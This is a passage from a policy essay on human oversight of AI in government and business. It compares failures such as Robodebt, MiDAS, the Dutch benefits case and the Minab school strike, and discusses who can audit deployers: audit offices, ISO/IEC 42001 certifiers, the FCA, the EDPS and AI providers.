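On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

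Most public information about the US strike on a school in Iran comes from press reports citing US officials, who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) adds that an unreleased review of the strike pointed to cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that someone had noted that the site was a school, but the note was missed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that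 the site was military.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, since many people can review targets at once and some of the work may have been done long before. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, did tell O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review what the systems recommend. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, nobody outside it can tell how much more time would have helped, or whether the reviewers needed a newer photograph.

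### Comparing the failures

The table sets the cases against what overseers need. The Minab entries are provisional.

| Case | Information | Time | Authority | Monitoring | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | No evidence of intent | None for fully automated findings | Staff applied the software's rules | Fivefold rise in fraud cases went unexamined | Off switch existed; used after 22 months |
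| Robodebt | Annual income instead of fortnightly | Scheme removed the slow checks | Staff could object but not end averaging | Legal advice and tribunal losses were available | Used after more than three years |
| Dutch benefits | No reason given for a high score | Not the main problem | Strict repayment rule left little room | No effective check on who got high scores | Model out of use after about seven years |
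| West Midlands | A quick search would have exposed the error | At most eight days for the report | Intelligence commander not involved | Chief constable unaware of AI use | Easy to delete before submission |
| Minab | Reportedly outdated | Reportedly very short | Unclear | Findings unpublished | None after the strike |

Poor information appears in most rows, and it limits how much the factors in the other columns can help. A Dutch official with twice as much time would still not have known why the model had flagged a family. Michigan's investigators could still have confirmed findings based on averaged wages even with full authority over every case, because they believed in the averages. Gaube and colleagues likewise put access to information first in their list of preconditions. Robodebt is the exception, because the people who understood the fault lacked authority and many of those with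 authority had reasons not to listen.

Formal overseers rarely raised the warnings that mattered. Many of these came from claimants' lawyers, parents, journalists and foreign police officers. Taylor and Palmen spoke up inside their agencies, without success. An assessor could ask an agency for the last three internal warnings about one of its systems and find out what happened to each. If there were none, that would be worth investigating too.

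The errors in these cases were also profitable or convenient for the agencies. Fraud penalties brought money into Michigan, Robodebt was supposed to save money, and the false match supported a recommendation that the police had already made. Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, criticizes the presumption of fraud in government systems and argues that existing legal protections are inadequate because lawmakers designed them to restrain people. That may be so, but a better law would also have to address agencies' incentive to look harder for errors that cost them money than for errors that cost others money.

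### The successes nobody investigates

All these cases were investigated because something went wrong, which seriously limits them as evidence. Governments don't set up inquiries when a caseworker quietly corrects a bad output. There are also many cases without an inquiry. In *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the British campaign group Open Rights Group counts about 1,500 public contracts for AI in the UK, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and complains that the public can see little of how agencies use AI. Some of those systems may be failing unnoticed, while others may have excellent overseers.

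This makes it risky to infer causes from failures alone. If 18 of 20 failed agencies had ignored an internal warning, but so had 90% of agencies without a failure, ignored warnings would not distinguish the two groups. This could happen if staff send many warnings and most turn out to be mistaken. Hindsight also makes important warnings easier to spot. Investigators who know how Robodebt ended can pick out the 2014 legal advice at once, whereas officials at the time received it among hundreds of other documents. The comparison within MiDAS is valuable partly because it avoids some of this problem, since both groups of cases come from one agency in the same period.

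Researchers have measured the benefit of human review in at least one public deployment, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, where hotline workers partly compensated for a fault in the tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions there. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9%, and it would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers told the researchers that they looked at each family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

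A smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, and the results on accuracy were more mixed. The 20% is an estimate, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. But unlike the Dutch officials, these workers could check a score against the call and the family's records.

Agencies could make such successes easier to study by recording the errors their staff catch. Airlines and pilots do something similar with near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from them since 1976, most about flights on which nobody was hurt. A benefits office could log each wrong output its staff stopped and the clue that revealed it. The log would provide evidence about the staff's oversight before anyone was harmed.

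## Who checks deployers and what the checks can show

A benefits office that logs the errors its staff catch also decides which errors to log, so outsiders can't rely on the log unless someone else checks it. Gaston Moonen, in an editorial for ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the European Court of Auditors, asks which institutions have the reputation, capacity and ability to review AI-generated information in a way that inspires trust. Anyone who reviews a deployer needs the same qualities and enough power to get changes made.

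### Six possible assessors

The entries in this table are judgments based on what each assessor usually does.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer itself | Full, including night shifts | None | Knows the work, may know little about the AI | Full, if managers want to use it |
| Internal auditors | Almost full | Partial, as the deployer employs them | Strong on controls, variable on AI | Report to the board |
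| National audit office | Records and staff of public bodies | High | Strong on administration, newer to AI | Recommendations and pressure from parliament |
| Sector regulator | Can demand information from firms it supervises | High | Knows the industry | Orders, restrictions and fines |
| Certification body | Whatever the certificate covers | Partial, as the deployer pays | Strong on management systems | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
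| AI provider | Its own logs, little of what staff do | Low, as it sells to the deployer | Knows the product best | Can end access, but loses a customer |

Only the deployer can easily plant errors in its own queue all year, but the manager who orders the test may also have to answer for a bad result. Internal auditors are well placed to choose the errors because they have nearly the same access and don't run the department. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organizations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. At present, internal auditors often find an error only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

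### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, had to write its own criteria for algorithms because the government had none. It developed them with many government organizations. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that the court tested whether the criteria were useful before applying them more widely. The resulting framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as who can log in. It also covers ethics, which the court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes as concerned with the "human dimension". This includes respect for human autonomy, meaning that people must be able to check the algorithm's decisions.

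*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers nine algorithms from nine organizations, which the Netherlands Court of Audit chose using a risk analysis. Some only supported staff, for example by finding the right address for a traffic fine, while others made part of the decision, for example on housing benefit. Six of the nine did not meet the basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

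The two-thirds failure rate may not hold across the Dutch government's algorithms, because the court deliberately looked for risk when it chose the nine it audited. Even if it had chosen them at random, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate would run from 35% to 88%.

The result also provides little information about the officials who work with the algorithms. An auditor can use documents, interviews and system settings to establish that an official is able to check a decision, but the court's basic requirements don't include a measure of what share of errors officials catch. An algorithm could therefore pass even if the officials working with it approved every decision.

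The Social Insurance Bank had switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The court warned that this has risks too, because staff must do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends switching a system off should therefore ask whether the agency has practiced working without it.

Two years later the court examined more systems in less depth. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 organizations, which listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experimental. The organizations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and had published only 5%, or about 22, in the government's Algorithm Register. Irrgang, a member of the court's board, said, "You can only control the risks when you know them" (NL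 Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems*, 2024).

The 2024 figures are self-reported, so they can't confirm that the assessed systems were as safe as the organizations said. The court concluded that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. US agencies that removed the "high-impact" label from their systems had a similar incentive. An auditor could check the agencies' labels by independently classifying a random sample of 40 systems and comparing the results.

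### The Australian Taxation Office

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) assessed whether the tax office, whose income records had been used for Robodebt, had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. The auditors examined three areas: governance; the design, development and deployment of AI; and monitoring, evaluation and reporting. They rated the arrangements "partly effective" in all three, according to Austaxpolicy's *Auditor General Report Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*.

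IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals* reports that the tax office had 43 AI models in production. The office was not adequately monitoring the 14 newest, some of which automatically flagged possible non-compliance for review (InnovationAus, 2025). This finding is more informative than a missing policy would be, because it concerns work staff should have been doing. If nobody monitors a model that flags taxpayers, the officers who review the flags are the main protection against its mistakes.

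But the audit's criteria cover the arrangements around the models, so its rating doesn't measure how well those officers do their job. In a further audit, experienced colleagues could decide 200 flagged cases again without seeing the original decisions. If the officers had confirmed 190 flags and their colleagues supported only 150, at least 40 confirmations would need an explanation. Tax law suits this kind of test because the correct answer often follows from the documents.

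The auditors made seven recommendations, including that the tax office join up its AI and automation strategies, clarify who is accountable and review its risk controls, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian tax agency to implement audit report’s recommendations on AI governance* (2025). The Australian Taxation Office's *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025) says the agency accepted all seven in full. Acceptance doesn't prove that anything has changed, so a later audit has to check. The Australian National Audit Office's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists the agency's management of data and analytics as a possible audit subject but does not yet commit to examining it.

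The Australian National Audit Office describes assurance on the governance of new technology as a first step in responding to AI, so it would be unfair to treat this audit as a failed test of human review. Starting with governance makes sense because an auditor needs a list of models before choosing one to test, and weak monitoring is worth fixing whether or not the reviewers are good.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

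A private company usually has no national auditor, but it can hire a certification body. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organization decides how to develop or use AI and checks that it follows those decisions. Both providers and deployers can seek certification.

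The organization first chooses which departments and activities the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies omitting any of the 38 in the standard's annex. Auditors read these documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether the organization does what it wrote down. They look for evidence of competence, impact assessments, internal audits and corrections of earlier problems. They normally return for a shorter visit each year and repeat the full assessment every three years.

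An audit can reveal more than a review of documents. Auditors may discover, for example, that a hospital hasn't held its monthly AI safety meeting since March. But they check only samples, which may leave out the night shift. The standard doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, a maximum time for halting a system, or a limit on cases per overseer. Certification also doesn't show that a particular AI system is accurate.

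A certificate also covers only the parts of an organization within its scope. A bank's certificate might cover the team that builds its chatbot but not the loan department. A certificate held by the maker of the head-scan tool covers how the maker manages AI, so the district hospital still has to show that it can oversee the tool. A customer should therefore ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and any serious problems the auditors found.

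A deployer can make certification more useful by choosing better objectives. The standard requires an organization to set objectives for its AI, measurable where practicable, and to decide what it will monitor. If the city hospital makes a catch rate of at least 80% one of its objectives, the auditors have to check whether it measures that rate and what it does after a bad result. If its objective is instead for 90% of staff to complete the course, the hospital can meet it without learning anything about missed bleeds.

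An organization seeking certification chooses and pays its certification body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers to limit this problem, and a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. These safeguards make auditors more likely to apply the management system standard properly, but they don't add a test of the people who oversee the AI.

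### The Financial Conduct Authority's examples

A sector regulator doesn't depend on the organization for its fee and can punish it. Ropes & Gray explains that in the UK, the FCA supervises AI through its existing rules, such as those on the treatment of consumers and the responsibilities of senior managers, and doesn't intend to introduce AI-specific ones. A parliamentary committee criticized this position in January 2026 and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

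The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, discussions with firms and AI testing programs. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) identifies three main subjects: consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something fails). Human review is relevant to all three. For example, a loan officer may be the last person who can notice that the AI has misjudged a vulnerable customer, and the bank needs enough officers to keep working when the tool is down.

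*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), a press summary of the FCA's findings, lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator had detected failings at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement. That number shows the problems are common, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many firms the FCA examined.

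An earlier FCA review, on the use of advanced AI in cybersecurity, shows more clearly what a regulator might ask about human review. Firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) lists the questions the FCA wants firms to consider, including who owns decisions about using the AI, whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess its outputs, and whether they can escalate important findings. These questions are sensible, but a firm can answer all of them with an organization chart, so an inspector would learn more by picking five AI findings from last month and asking what happened to each.

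The reviewer's place in the process also matters. *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*, by the law firm CMS, summarizes the FCA's separate review of AI's future in finance. It describes a "human in the loop" as an important way to reduce risk, provided firms think about how and where to place that person. If the bank's loan officer sees an application only after the refusal letter has gone out, she can correct the record but can't prevent the refusal.

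Lawyers disagree about how much the October examples help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. In an analysis on LawFuel, Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. A firm can do that and still be unsure what the FCA requires at minimum, because examples of good practice don't set a minimum standard. But a fixed minimum would suit some firms badly, and the FCA can revise examples more quickly than rules.

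The regulator could collect stronger evidence through AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight (FOW, 2026). It could ask a participating bank to plant 50 wrong recommendations and report how many its officers caught. Firms that volunteer are probably more confident than the rest, so the result would show how the industry's better firms perform.

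### Supervising the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the market surveillance authority for EU institutions under the AI Act, so it can check the European Commission or an EU agency as a deployer. It also helps these institutions prepare. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, wrote about the EU administration's readiness for the Act in the same issue of ECA Journal.

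The EDPS learns of the institutions' problems early by advising them, since an agency is more likely to tell an adviser than an inspector that it has no trained overseers. But advising can also make later enforcement awkward, because the EDPS may have to judge arrangements it recommended. For example, an agency that uses AI to rank job applicants could ask for advice on its written procedure in 2026, then present the same procedure as proof of compliance after the high-risk duties begin. The EDPS should then test the agency's reviewers as well as rereading the procedure.

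The European Data Protection Supervisor's power to fine EU institutions may have limited effect. The AI Act allows fines of up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches, but the money goes into the EU's general budget. A public finding that an institution's reviewers missed half the errors planted in a test might embarrass it more than a fine.

### What AI companies ask of their customers

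Providers set their own conditions for high-stakes uses. Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, sets requirements for customers who use its models for advice or decisions that directly affect individuals in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final or reaches those individuals, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and giving tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

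Neither policy sets a minimum review time or requires the customer to prove that reviews take place. A clinic whose doctors approved each AI draft in 1.2 seconds, the average in Cigna's records, could still claim that qualified professionals had reviewed every draft.

Both companies look for prohibited uses and can suspend accounts. This works best when the request itself is evidence of a prohibited use, such as a request for malware. It is much harder to detect that the doctor signed a draft without reviewing it, because both steps take place in the clinic's own software. OpenAI has also required organizations to verify their identity before using some of its models, but that only establishes who the customer is.

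There is a good case for providers to go further. A provider can see problems across many customers, so it may recognize a fault that each hospital takes for an isolated mistake. It knows what changed in the latest version, and it can restrict access without waiting for a new law. Some providers also run the software that overseers use. The maker of the head-scan tool might be able to see that one hospital's doctors accept every result within three seconds, and warn the hospital before a patient is harmed.

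The most serious objection to providers assessing their own customers is the commercial conflict of interest. A provider that gives a large bank a failing result loses the bank's fees, perhaps to a competitor with an easier test. It could also blame its own model's errors on the bank officers it had certified, making them a moral crumple zone. Deployers already depend heavily on providers' assurances about their products, and an assessment by the same company would increase that dependence.

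Most providers also see too little to check a customer's oversight. A bank's provider, for example, receives the loan application and returns a recommendation, but the bank keeps the records of the officer's decision and the borrower's later payments. The provider would need those records to calculate a catch rate. Customers have good reasons to refuse to share such records, including medical confidentiality and data protection law, and some choose contracts under which the provider keeps as little of their data as possible.

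Providers could greatly reduce the cost of assessments by assessing only customers that use the AI for high-stakes decisions. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and each assessment takes two people two days. Assessing every customer once a year would take 40,000 working days, or about 180 full-time assessors. If only 500 customers use the AI for high-stakes decisions, nine assessors would be enough. But the provider would have to identify those 500, and it may know what a customer does with a general-purpose model only from what the customer chooses to declare.

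Drug regulation offers a way to reduce the commercial conflict. In the United States, doctors can prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, only if they join a safety program shared by its manufacturers. Because the regulator requires the program, no manufacturer can win customers by dropping it. A law could similarly require every provider of, say, credit-scoring AI to sell only to lenders whose overseers had passed an independent test. The comparison is imperfect because the risk from isotretinoin is well understood and much the same in every clinic, while a credit model's errors depend on the lender's customers and change with each update.

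Providers could help without judging deployers themselves. They have records of errors from many deployers, which auditors and regulators lack. With the deployers' permission and personal details removed, they could give some of these errors to independent assessors to use in planted-error tests. A provider would be tempted to leave out the most embarrassing errors, so the assessors should add ones that the deployer's own staff have found.
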